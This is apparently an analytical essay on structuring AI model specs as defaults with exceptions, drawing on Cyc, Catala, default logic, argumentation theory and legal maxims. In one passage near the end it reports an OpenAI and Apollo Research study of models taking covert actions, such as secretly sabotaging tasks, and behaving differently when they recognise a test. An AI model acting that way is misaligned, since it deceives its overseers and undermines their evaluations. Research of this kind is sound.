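The assumption of good intentions has root rank, but its text describes it as a default that must never override instructions from higher levels, and no level is higher than root. A separate assumption in the same section, that users have a weak preference for kindness and truth, holds "unless given evidence to the contrary". The assumption of good intentions has no such clause, and a reader could take the omission as deliberate. Zhang and colleagues found in their stress test that this assumption clashed with safety restrictions. Maintainers could add an exception for conversations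 that contain evidence of harmful intent and say how strong the evidence must be.

In the runnable-code rule, "typically" has the same function as "not ab₁(x)". Maintainers could add that a case is abnormal if the user supplied the code and asked that nothing else change. The model would then add comments to the faulty script without fixing the missing colon. As with scoping, maintainers still have to make this decision themselves, but writing the rule in this form shows them where one is needed.

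### Catala, a language for writing statutes

Laws often state a general rule and list its exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. Catala is a programming language for turning such texts into working programs. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based it on a form of Reiter's default logic that also ranks defaults.

Their main example is a US tax rule, section 121. People who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The following paragraphs limit this exclusion, and then change the limit:

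| Seller | What applies | Largest untaxed gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single person | The general limit | $250,000 |
| A couple filing jointly, both of whom lived there long enough | An exception that doubles the limit | $500,000 |
| A couple filing jointly, only one of whom lived there long enough | The sum of what each could exclude if unmarried | $250,000 + $0 |
| Someone who used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years | A later paragraph that cancels the exclusion | $0 |

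Someone who read only the opening paragraph would not learn that there was a limit. Merigoux and colleagues therefore warn that a reader must read the entire law before applying any of it.

Programmers usually test for special cases first and put the general case last, which is the reverse of the order in the law. In Catala, they can keep the law's order and write the code for each exception next to the paragraph it comes from. The basic unit is:

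(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c)

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that when a rule's condition is true, the rule gives its default result unless one of its exceptions applies. For the limit in section 121, the default is $250,000 and one of the exceptions is $500,000 for qualifying couples. If two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, the program reports an error instead of choosing one.

Merigoux and colleagues proved that the main steps of translating Catala into ordinary code are correct. They also wrote France's family benefits in Catala and reported that this uncovered a bug in the official implementation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports instead that Catala's results matched the official simulator and that OpenFisca, another program for calculating benefits, was missing a rule. On either account, writing out the exceptions exposed a mistake in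 existing software.

*Experience report* describes how researchers then used Catala to replicate a larger system, CRISTAL, which a French agency uses to calculate housing benefits. *CUTECat* (2024) adds a testing tool that runs a Catala program, records the conditions behind each result and searches for inputs that would produce a different result. A spec's maintainers could use the same idea to write a test request for every exception.

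Language models can do some of the translation from law to code. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, given a few examples from French tax law, wrote Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but valid code can still misstate the law. The evidence for Catala's accuracy is also incomplete. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, researchers have compared such programs with official software, calculators or single official outcomes, but not with independent records of what happened in real cases as the law changed.

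Catala's success is better evidence for writing rules as defaults with exceptions than for translating a spec into a formal language. Merigoux and colleagues designed it for laws that work like calculations, such as taxes and pensions, where nobody expects much human judgment. A program can work out whether someone lived in a house for two years, but not whether an instruction is ambiguous or a monologue is sincere.

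Maintainers can borrow one practice from Catala's users, who begin by listing the facts their rules will depend on, including those the law leaves implicit. For the commented script, the list would include who wrote the code, whether anyone intends to run it and whether the user wants faults corrected. Only the first is clear from the request, so maintainers can see early that the model will have to ask about the others or guess.

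### Exceptions that never end

The main objection to this form is that nobody can finish the list of exceptions. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and Lenat's two dozen unstated conditions on carrying an umbrella are an example. Exceptions also have exceptions. An injured canary may be unable to fly, but a missing claw would not stop it. Writers who stop early will leave the rule wrong in some cases, but continuing will make it too long to use.

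Longer lists may also be harder for models to apply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading language models on difficult chains of exceptions drawn from the British Nationality Act 1981, and reports that their reasoning can collapse. In such a chain, overlooking the last exception can reverse the answer. Formal methods had an early success with the same Act in 1986, when Sergot and colleagues wrote it as a computer program that treated any statement it could not prove as false. The program therefore assumed that no exception applied unless it could prove that one did, which is a practical version of "not abnormal".

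An "unless abnormal" clause answers the objection because it doesn't require a complete list of exceptions. The writers name the exceptions they have thought of, and the clause covers the rest. In one Model Spec example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The Model Spec marks a blunt "no" as a violation, because the user may be a parent with a child listening, and recommends an answer that keeps the magic alive without asserting anything false. Someone drafting a rule about direct answers probably wouldn't list the tooth fairy as an exception, but most adults would recognize it as one.

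The rule "birds fly unless they are abnormal" lets the program conclude that Tweety flies without first ruling out broken wings, cages and every other obstacle. Anyone who says that Tweety is an exception has to point to something that makes it one. The rule is therefore not empty, though it may seem to mean only that birds fly unless they don't. A rule about direct answers works in the same way if the model answers directly by default and needs a specific reason, such as a child listening, to do anything else.

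The clause leaves more to judgment in a spec than it did in Cyc. Cyc's inference engine could treat a bird as abnormal only if that followed from statements in the knowledge base, so in practice its exceptions were the ones the staff had supplied. A language model can recognize an exception that nobody wrote down, but it can also infer one that doesn't exist.

### What room for judgment costs

An open clause makes behavior harder to predict, and predictability is one of OpenAI's reasons for writing defaults. A model could in theory derive many defaults from broader principles, but OpenAI says that doing so for each request would be impractical and would make the model's behavior less predictable. In October 2026, however, OpenAI said that it wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A model that may decide what counts as abnormal could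 soften its answer about the tooth fairy in one conversation and answer bluntly in the next, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

An open exception clause also lets users argue that the exception applies to them. The Model Spec warns against letting a user's message change how the model interprets higher-ranking rules, even if the user claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. If such a rule contained an open clause, a user could present any emergency, real or invented, as the abnormal case. The writers can prevent this by giving the rule a closed list of exceptions or none, as OpenAI did with the scope of autonomy, but the model will then sometimes follow the rule when it would be better not to.

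A wrong judgment about style does little harm, so style guidelines can allow exceptions they don't list. For actions that are hard to undo, the maintainers can let an unlisted exception justify stopping to ask, but not going ahead. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete all promotional emails from the past six months, and one of them contains a plane ticket for next week. The agent has good reason to think the user didn't mean that email, so it can leave it in place and ask. If it finds a promotional email more than six months old, it may not delete it just because the user probably wouldn't miss it.

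Maintainers can recover some predictability by having the model record each unlisted exception it relies on. If tickets keep turning up among promotional emails, maintainers can add that exception to the rule, much as Cyc's staff added a missing assumption after a wrong answer. The list will never be complete, but the model will rely on its own judgment less often in common cases.

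## Deciding which rule wins when defaults collide

An exception settles a conflict between defaults only if the writers foresaw that conflict. Otherwise, two defaults can apply to the same case, and neither has an exception that makes it yield to the other. Researchers usually study this problem using an example called the Nixon diamond.

### The Nixon diamond

Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. With abnormality conditions, the two defaults are:

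Quaker(x) and not ab₁(x) → pacifist(x)

Republican(x) and not ab₂(x) → not pacifist(x)

If a program applies the Quaker default first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist. It then can't apply the Republican default, which would contradict that conclusion, so it must treat Nixon as an abnormal Republican. If it applies the Republican default first, it concludes that Nixon was not a pacifist and must treat him as an abnormal Quaker. In Reiter's logic, each result is an extension, a set of conclusions to which the program can't consistently add anything by applying another default, and the two extensions are equally good.

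McCarthy's circumscription doesn't choose between them either. It worked for Tweety and Opus because one possibility had fewer abnormalities than the other, but here each has exactly one.

A program can pick one extension arbitrarily, or it can accept only what holds in both. The second policy is more cautious but still allows some conclusions. If pacifists and their opponents both usually follow foreign policy closely, then Nixon did so in both extensions. Some logicians distrust such a conclusion because every argument for it includes a disputed step, but it can be useful in a spec. The model should add the comments and return only code whether or not it repairs the script, so it can settle that much before deciding about the missing colon.

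### How Cyc compares arguments

To decide whether a statement p is true, Cyc works through four steps:

1. It gathers the arguments for p and the arguments for not-p.
2. It discards every argument that rests on an assumption it knows to be false.
3. It compares the remaining arguments using preference rules, which specify which of two competing arguments wins.
4. It concludes p if an argument for p beats all the remaining arguments against it, and not-p in the reverse case. Otherwise it concludes neither.

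Cyc's builders expressed this in an "argumentation axiom". In slightly simplified notation:

for(a, p) and not invalid(a) and, for every b, [for(b, not-p) → invalid(b) or preferred(a, b)] → true(p)

A proposition is true if there is a valid argument for it and every argument for the opposite is either invalid or loses to that argument.

With only the facts above, Cyc has one argument that Nixon was a pacifist and one that he was not. Both are valid and no preference rule covers them, so the answer is "unknown". Nixon joined the US Navy in 1942, although as a Quaker he could have claimed exemption. If the staff add that fact and a rule that Quakers who volunteer for military service are abnormal in the sense of ab₁, Cyc discards the Quaker argument in step 2. The Republican argument then has no competitor, and Cyc concludes by default that Nixon was not a pacifist.

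The staff could instead have added a preference rule that, on questions of war, arguments from religion beat arguments from party. Without the fact about the navy, Cyc would have concluded that Nixon was a pacifist. A preference rule produces a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong. If the staff add both the rule and the fact about the navy, the fact determines the answer, because Cyc discards invalid arguments before it compares the rest.

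### Preference rules as part of the knowledge base

Guha and his colleagues kept the rules for which arguments are better in the knowledge base, where they could revise them, rather than in the axiom. Like any other statement there, a preference rule could have conditions, hold only in one context, or be a default with its own exceptions. If the builders had put the rule about religion and party into the logic, it would have applied everywhere.

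Researchers had proposed several general theories of inheritance that led to different conclusions about the same examples. Some other builders of such systems similarly stopped looking for the right theory and let users program their own.

A spec's maintainers could likewise put the rule "When a program will read the output, rules about format beat rules about commentary" only in the context for such output. But preference rules can conflict too. Maintainers then need another rule to choose between them, and that rule may also conflict with others.

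### When the more specific rule wins

The rule about penguins should beat the rule about birds because every penguin is a bird. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Touretzky developed this idea into a general method for inheritance. In a standard example, Clyde is a royal elephant, and elephants are usually gray but royal elephants usually aren't. Touretzky's method applies the rule about royal elephants because all royal elephants are elephants and not the reverse. A program could also pick that rule because it takes fewer steps to reach. But if someone added the redundant statement that Clyde is an elephant, both rules would be equally close and the program couldn't choose between them. Touretzky's method still picks the rule about royal elephants because it doesn't depend on the number of steps.

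Poole's *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985) extended this preference to default reasoning in general by treating defaults as possible hypotheses in a scientific theory. When two explanations lead to opposite answers, the more specific one wins. Roughly, one explanation is more specific than another if the second applies wherever the first does, but not the reverse.

Preferring the more specific rule gives no answer for Nixon, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subgroup of the other. In other cases it gives a bad answer. In the system-level conflict that Xie and colleagues confirmed, a law bans some information and also bans any mention of the omission. The model's duty to obey the law applies in every conversation. Its duty to tell users about legal omissions is more specific, because it applies only when the law makes the model leave something out. If the more specific rule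 won, the model would have to break the law, which OpenAI presumably doesn't want.

### Explicit priorities between defaults

In the 1990s Gerhard Brewka extended default logic so that people could rank the defaults. The program applies the highest-ranked default that fits the case, then the next one that doesn't contradict what it has already concluded. If the Quaker default ranks above the Republican one, the program concludes that Nixon is a pacifist.

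Separate decisions about priority may not fit together. Imagine that three teams at a company each write one for a medical assistant:

- A warning about side effects beats the user's limit on length.
- The user's limit on length beats a reassuring introduction.
- A reassuring introduction beats a warning about side effects.

Each priority is defensible, the last perhaps because a blunt warning could frighten an anxious user. But no ranking satisfies all three, so the program has no default to apply first. A simple check can find cycles like this, and the teams then have to decide which priority to change.

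Like numerical weights, a complete ranking decides which rule wins in many pairs that its writers never considered. Narrow preference rules for the four confirmed user-level conflicts would involve much less guesswork, but they wouldn't help with conflicts that the audit missed.

### Arguments that defeat other arguments

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995 that a program could decide which arguments to accept by considering only which arguments attack which, not what they contain. The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument those attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

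Argument A is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and argument B is that he was not one, because he was a Republican. A and B attack each other, so the program has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts neither. Argument C is that Nixon volunteered for the navy and was therefore not a typical Quaker. When C is added, nothing attacks it, so the program accepts C, rejects A and then accepts B, which matches Cyc's result.

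*Justification and Defeat*, by the philosopher John Pollock, represents reasoning as a graph whose links show what defeats what, and a belief is justified if it remains undefeated. Pollock also distinguished rebutting an argument, which means supporting the opposite conclusion, from undercutting it, which means removing the reason to believe its conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In the example of the commented script, if the user is a teacher preparing a debugging exercise, that undercuts the argument for repairing the code, because the reason for wanting code to run doesn't apply.

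Dung's method gives no answer when arguments attack each other in a circle. If Alice testifies that Bob is lying, Bob testifies that Carol is lying, and Carol testifies that Alice is lying, the program can accept none of them. If it accepted Alice's testimony, it would have to reject Bob's. Nothing would then count against Carol's testimony, so it would have to accept that Alice is lying.

Researchers also disagree about whether a disputed argument can block another argument. Suppose a user asks for a violent story, and the fiction context permits graphic detail. The user's messages contain some evidence that the user is 15 and equally good evidence that the user is 30. On one view, the argument from the user's youth is unresolved, so the model should ignore it and allow the detail. On the other, the argument still counts against the permission because nobody has refuted it. Cyc's axiom has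 the second effect, since it discards an argument only if one of its assumptions is known to be false. That seems better for protective rules, but for rules about style it could leave a model undecided too often.

### Three maxims from law

Lawyers use three maxims to summarize how courts usually choose between conflicting laws. Each resembles something in the Model Spec.

| Maxim | Latin name | Counterpart in the Model Spec |
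|---|---|---|
| The higher law wins | *lex superior* | Authority levels |
| The more specific law wins | *lex specialis* | Exceptions to broader rules |
| The later law wins | *lex posterior* | A later message beats an earlier one at the same level |

Authority levels are simply the first maxim applied to a model's instructions.

Preferring the later rule can fail because the newer instruction may be a mistake. Suppose a user tells an agent not to let her manager see a draft, and an hour later tells it to send the draft to the whole team, which includes the manager. The user probably didn't mean to cancel her earlier instruction, and would be dismayed if the agent sent her manager the draft.

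Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, calls the assumption that newer information is better "recency-prejudice". In one of his examples, someone reads an article about the Hubble telescope that names Mars as the first planet. The reader accepts most of the article but rejects the name and concludes that the writer meant Mercury. Perlis argues that new information has to compete with old beliefs on equal terms.

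The maxims can also contradict one another. Brewka used an example from the legal scholar Thomas Gordon about a lender who has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan. Possession is enough to protect the lender's claim under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires the lender to file a document, which this lender hasn't done. The Code is newer, so the maxim that later law prevails favors the lender. But the Act is federal law and the Code is state law, so the maxim that higher law prevails goes against the lender. Brewka writes the maxims as defaults and adds a priority between them, which in this example puts the maxim about higher law first.

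The Model Spec also considers rank before recency, so a later message can override an earlier one only if both have the same rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, interprets the spec as favoring explicit instructions over implicit ones within a level, and then later instructions over earlier ones.

### The commented script under each method

In the commented script, the preservation rule favors leaving the missing colon out, and the runnable-code rule favors adding it. None of the methods clearly determines which rule should win.

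| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Authority | No answer, because both rules are at user level |
| Specificity | No answer, because neither rule's situations contain the other's |
| Later rule | No answer, because the spec's rules have no order in time |
| Explicit over implicit | Perhaps leave the fault |
| Cyc's comparison, without a preference rule | Neither side wins |

Specificity doesn't settle which rule wins because neither rule is a special case of the other. The preservation rule also covers translating a letter, and the runnable-code rule also covers writing a new program. They overlap only when a user wants working code changed in some limited way.

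Courts prefer a later law because they presume that lawmakers knew the earlier one and meant to change it. OpenAI's changelog could show which of these rules is later, but there is no sign that OpenAI wrote either one to replace the other.

Preferring explicit instructions looks more promising, but it supports leaving the colon out only weakly. The user explicitly asked for comments, and any wish for a working script is only implied. But the user didn't ask the model to keep the fault, either. Both rules are guesses about what people want when they haven't mentioned it.

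### What the Model Spec prescribes within a level

OpenAI's April 2025 version told models to default to inaction when two rules at "platform" level, then the highest, conflicted. The October version kept this instruction for root rules. Neither version extends it to user-level rules, where it would work badly because inaction on the commented script would mean returning nothing. Inaction can cause harm even at the top level, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new server could leave them unusable.

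When instructions are ambiguous or inconsistent, the October 2025 text directs the model to consider the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation. If the user's intent remains unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings, or a "safe guess", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. An agent should try to avoid irreversible harm. The October text also lets a model ignore an instruction it suspects is mistaken, which was not among the reasons listed in April. In the case of the draft and the manager, this would give the agent a reason to check before sending anything.

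The advice only partly helps with the script. No higher rule favors either side, its purpose isn't clear from the request, and a user who wants only code leaves little room for stating assumptions.

The October 2026 version updates the chain of command, which covers how to resolve conflicts, according to Newsroom America. Mowshowitz's summary is that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. He also reports that the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. This advice is for unclear requests, but the request in the commented script is clear enough. The model still needs a decision about which of OpenAI's own rules matters more.

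### Responding when neither rule wins

Cyc can leave a question open, but an assistant has to respond. Perlis argues that a contradiction is often the best guide to what to do next. Someone who reaches for a coffee cup without looking and doesn't find it can't tell which of two beliefs is wrong, so they look, and they avoid relying on either belief until they know. For a model, the equivalent of looking is usually asking the user.

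Asking isn't the only option, and the best choice depends on what each response would cost the two likely kinds of user.

| Response | User who wants to run the script | Teacher who wants the fault left in |
|---|---|---|
| Add the colon silently | Gets a working script | Loses the exercise and may not notice |
| Leave the fault silently | Gets an error when running it | Gets what they wanted |
| Leave the fault and flag it in a comment | Has to add one colon | Has to delete one comment |
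| Ask first | Has to answer a question | Has to answer a question |
| Comment on the other nine lines only | Gets an error and an unexplained gap | Has to write the missing comment |
| Decline | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |

Flagging the fault in a comment seems best because neither user loses much. The comment could include the corrected line, so both versions are available. The response still breaks the runnable-code rule, but the damage is small and visible.

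Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess could do far more harm than an extra message, as it could if the script controlled a medical pump. Asking is much less useful when another program sends the request and no person will see the question. In that case, leaving the fault in place has an advantage over guessing at a repair, because a script that fails to start is easier to notice than one that runs and does the wrong thing.

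Models shouldn't have to work this out afresh each time. Once maintainers have made a decision, they can write it down as a preference rule:

*If a user submits code and asks for a change other than a repair, preserving the code takes priority over making it run. Mention any fault in a comment.*

The exception suggested earlier for the runnable-code rule would have much the same effect as a preference rule. The two differ mainly in upkeep, because an exception belongs to one rule, while a preference rule can cover a group of conflicts. For example, "Preserving the user's material takes priority over correcting it" would settle both the script and the translation about Canberra. It would also require a model to translate a dangerous drug dose without mentioning the error, so the maintainers should keep the rule narrow or add an exception for serious harm.

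For the legal omission, they could write that obeying the law takes priority over telling the user something was left out, but that the model should decline the whole request if an incomplete answer would mislead. Declining in those cases would still serve part of the purpose of disclosure, which is presumably to keep users from mistaking a censored answer for a full one.

### Testing stated rankings of values

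Maintainers could give a model a ranked list of values and let it work out individual cases, instead of writing preference rules for particular conflicts. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) used a tool called ConflictScope to test how well this works. Given any list of values, the tool picks two, generates a scenario in which they conflict, and has a language model write the message a user might send in that scenario. The model under test replies freely. The tool uses these replies, collected across many scenarios, to infer how the model ranks the values.

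The researchers also presented conflicts as multiple-choice questions. Compared with their answers to these, the models' open-ended replies gave less support to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more to personal values, such as the user's autonomy. A model might pick the cautious answer in a quiz and then behave less cautiously with a user, so maintainers shouldn't check a preference rule just by asking a model which option it would choose.

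When Liu and colleagues put a detailed ranking of the values in the system prompt, the models' choices matched the intended ranking 14% better, which they describe as moderate success. A written ranking evidently influences models, but it doesn't ensure that the higher-ranked value wins. Developers can also train a model on a ranking, which may work better or worse than stating it in a prompt.

Even a perfectly obedient model would need a very detailed list of priorities to handle the commented script. Ranking helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness doesn't settle the conflict, because both rules are ways of being helpful to the same user. The list would have to rank fidelity to the user's text against the quality of the result, and the right order depends on the task.

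### Rules of interpretation for models

Courts also use rules, which American lawyers call canons of construction, to interpret a single law. Luxi He and colleagues adapted this practice to language models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They focused on ambiguous rules, where readers disagree about whether a response complies.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they revised ambiguous rules until readers disagreed less, much as a legislature amends an unclear law. In the second, they left the rules alone and added instructions to the prompt on how to interpret them, similar to the canons that guide judges in interpreting laws. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, by measuring how consistently a panel of models judged the scenarios. Both significantly improved consistency.

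This is encouraging for maintainers who can't foresee every conflict, because one instruction about interpretation can apply to all the rules in a spec. But readers can be consistent and still be wrong. A panel told to prefer the more specific rule might agree unanimously that the model should break the law on legal omissions.

Another old objection to canons is that they conflict with each other. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn listed 28 pairs of opposing canons that courts accept. Under one canon, a court may not go beyond the text of a law, but under its opposite, it may do so to carry out the law's purpose. A model that kept to the text of the user's request would add comments and leave the colon out, while one that considered the purpose of the request might reasonably add the colon, since most scripts are meant to be run. Maintainers who give a model canons therefore have to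 specify which of them takes priority, and for the script that is nearly the same decision as choosing between the two original rules.

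## Getting a language model to apply the right rules

A preference rule is useful only if the model recognizes when it applies. In Cyc, whoever asks a question also names the microtheory in which to answer it, so the system doesn't have to identify the context. *Autonomous Classification of Knowledge into an Ontology* (Taylor, Matuszek et al., 2007) illustrates why the context matters with two statements: Count Dracula was a vampire, and vampires do not exist. A question about vampires gets one answer in a microtheory for the novel and another in one for the real world. A chatbot user who asks how to keep vampires out of the house doesn't name a context. The user may be designing a game, reassuring a child or actually afraid of vampires, and the model has to infer which from the conversation.

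### What replaces the inference engine

| Task | In Cyc | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the context | The person or program asking the question names it | The model infers it, unless the company or a developer supplies it |
| Find the rules | The engine follows inheritance links from the named microtheory | The model reads the rules in its prompt or recalls them from training |
| Apply the rules | The engine uses each statement exactly as written | The model interprets each rule |

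A mistake in the first task makes the results of the others unreliable. For example, a model that mistakes a frightened user for a game designer may follow every rule for fiction and still give a bad answer.

The company or developer can tell the model some of the context in a plain sentence, such as "A program will read this output", which is the closest equivalent to naming a microtheory. Of the five dimensions suggested earlier for dividing a spec, the company may know the user's age from the account, and a developer knows whether a program will read the output. The model usually has to infer the task type, and whether the user wants fiction or fact, from the conversation. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model.

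### Automatic placement in Cyc

By 2007 Cyc contained about 4.6 million statements in 23,627 microtheories. A trained member of staff could easily take several minutes to choose a microtheory for a new statement, so Taylor and colleagues tested whether a program could do it. Their programs treated each statement as an unordered list of terms. The simplest method, naive Bayes, gives every microtheory m a score for a statement with the terms t₁ to tₙ:

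score(m) = P(m) × P(t₁ | m) × … × P(tₙ | m)

P(m) is the share of all statements that are in m, and P(t | m) measures how common the term t is in m. For the statement that a cat is a mammal, a biology microtheory scores well if "cat" and "mammal" are both common in it. The program chooses the microtheory with the highest score. A second version also uses statistics from the more general microtheories above m, which helps when m contains few statements. The third method, a support vector machine, learns a boundary between the statements in each microtheory and all other statements.

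The researchers used about 32,000 statements from some 30 microtheories in the part of Cyc that describes Cyc and its staff. They trained each program on nine-tenths of the statements, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every statement. The support vector machine did best, with 98% precision (the share of its placements that were right) and 98% recall (the share of statements that it placed correctly). All the programs did worse on small microtheories, which gave them fewer examples to learn from.

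This was easier than placing statements anywhere in Cyc, because the researchers left out the smallest microtheories and all those limited to a period of time. For example, the statement that Ronald Reagan is president of the United States holds only from 20 January 1981 to 20 January 1989, but its terms don't indicate those dates. The researchers counted a placement as correct if it matched the staff's, although they thought the staff had probably misplaced some statements.

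Taylor and colleagues suggested finding misplaced statements by removing each statement from its context and seeing where a program that assigns statements to contexts would put it back. A spec's maintainers could similarly hide each rule's context, ask a language model to place the rule, and review the rules it places in a different context.

Recognizing the context of a request is harder than placing a rule in a context. Maintainers place a rule once and can check the result, but a model has to recognize the context in every conversation, usually with nobody checking. As with the statement about Reagan, the wording of many requests isn't enough to identify the context. "Write an email that would trick an employee into revealing a password" could come from a company's security trainer or from a thief. Errors also accumulate across dimensions. If a model judged each of five dimensions correctly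 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for only about 90% of requests (0.98⁵).

### Putting the whole spec in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model the rules is to include the entire spec in every prompt. The model then always has the current text, and no selection step can leave out a rule it needs.

A prompt's length alone needn't be a serious obstacle. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested models' recall of facts from an invented reference work of up to 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Recall was nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply.

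Following many rules at once is much harder than finding one fact. In a second experiment, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a single response. The rules covered things a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs, forbidden words and the exact opening text. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were current in 2026 but not the most capable available. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed every rule. Changing the layout from a list to prose, plain text or a table didn't prevent this.

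However, requiring a perfect response is a demanding standard. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Rules that apply | All followed, at 95% per rule | All followed, at 99% per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

A model can therefore follow the vast majority of 80 rules and still almost never produce a perfect response.

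Every rule in Eliav's experiment applied to every response, whereas most of the Model Spec's 405 rules don't apply to a given request. The rules about elections and self-harm, for example, don't apply when a user wants comments on a script. The result therefore means that a context in which dozens of rules apply at once will probably cause trouble, even if none of them conflict, but not that a whole spec can have at most 80 rules.

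Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) comes closer to separating the number of rules from how often they apply. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text contained as many replaceable words as possible, it could handle only about 18. Newer models can surely handle more, but the difference between the two conditions suggests that a rule takes up less of a model's capacity when it seldom applies.

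Results from more realistic tests are also mixed. AgentIF, a benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, used long instructions from real agent applications, some of them conditional. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these sets of instructions. AdvancedIF used conversations written by experts, with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met all the criteria in about 78% of cases. Both benchmarks date from 2025, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

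### Supplying only the relevant rules

With a divided spec, the model can receive fewer rules per request. In the earlier example, the 90 rules are divided into a core of 30 and six specialized contexts of ten each. When a request arrives, a separate program or model works out which contexts apply and adds them to the core. A request to add comments to a script might need the contexts for transforming material and for code, so the model would receive 50 rules instead of 90.

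This method fails when the selector omits a relevant context, because the model can't follow a rule it never receives. Suppose a pupil mentions being 15, discusses homework for ten messages, then writes, "Now make the battle scarier." A selector that reads only the last message will choose the fiction context and omit the one for minors. The selector should therefore read the whole conversation and include any context that might apply, since an unnecessary context usually does less harm than a missing one.

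The best evidence on how models handle a separate document for each subject comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, the Cisco study that uses disagreement between models to find ambiguities. Models labeled conversations for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Each category had its own "constitution", which listed the elements a conversation must contain to fit the category, set the order of decisions, and gave exclusions and worked examples. The harassment constitution was over 300 lines long.

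For each category, six models labeled 1,200 real conversations twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the full document. The table gives the number of conversations per thousand in which a model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harassment.

| Model | With a paragraph | With the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
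| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The rates are low partly because most of the conversations were clearly harmless, but the reduction is large, reaching a factor of 57 for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, the researchers varied how much detail they gave the models, not how they divided it. To test division, they would have to compare separate documents with one long document containing the same words. The study therefore supports writing detailed rules for each context and shows that capable models can use them, but it doesn't show that separating the contexts helps.

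Three models reading the nonviolent crime document failed to reach a unanimous answer in 8.4% of test cases, compared with 30.1% for three human annotators. One reason was that the annotators tended to put each conversation into a single category, for example filing some cases under financial harm without considering whether they also counted as nonviolent crime. The models treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question. A selector should do the same for contexts, because a story for a 15-year-old belongs to the contexts for both fiction and minors, and a program designed to identify "the" context may return only one.

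### Training on the spec

A company can also train a model on the rules, so that they needn't be in the prompt. OpenAI introduced a method for this, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it on its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. It works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI collects prompts and labels each with a safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behavior.
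2. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy text. It reasons about how the policy applies, then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
5. In a further round of training, the model answers new prompts and a judge with access to the policy rewards good answers.

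The policies for all the categories were long when combined, so in step 2 the model received the detailed text only for the labeled category, along with summaries of the others. This resembles a small core plus one specialized context. The label serves as the name of a microtheory, but it exists only during training, so the model has to recognize the category by itself once people are using it.

In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research applied the method to another kind of rule. They trained o3 and o4-mini on a short spec that forbids covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and this recognition made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

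Anthropic uses Claude's constitution more broadly. In January 2026 it said that Claude uses the text to help produce training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic has also used documents about a single subject. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained the original version on examples generated from a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 version evaluates the whole conversation instead of one message at a time.

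According to Newsroom America, OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on the values and principles in the October 2026 Model Spec, and will share results later.

The three ways of delivering rules fail differently:

| | Whole spec in the prompt | Selected rules | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognizes the context | The model | The selector | The model |
| How a revision takes effect | Edit the prompt | Edit one context | Train again |
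| Typical failure | The model overlooks a rule | The model never receives a rule | The model recalls a rule wrongly or follows an old version |

A company could train the model on the core, which should change rarely, and put specialized contexts in the prompt, where maintainers can revise them quickly. If the selector missed a context, the model would still have been trained on the most important rules.

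### Following authority levels

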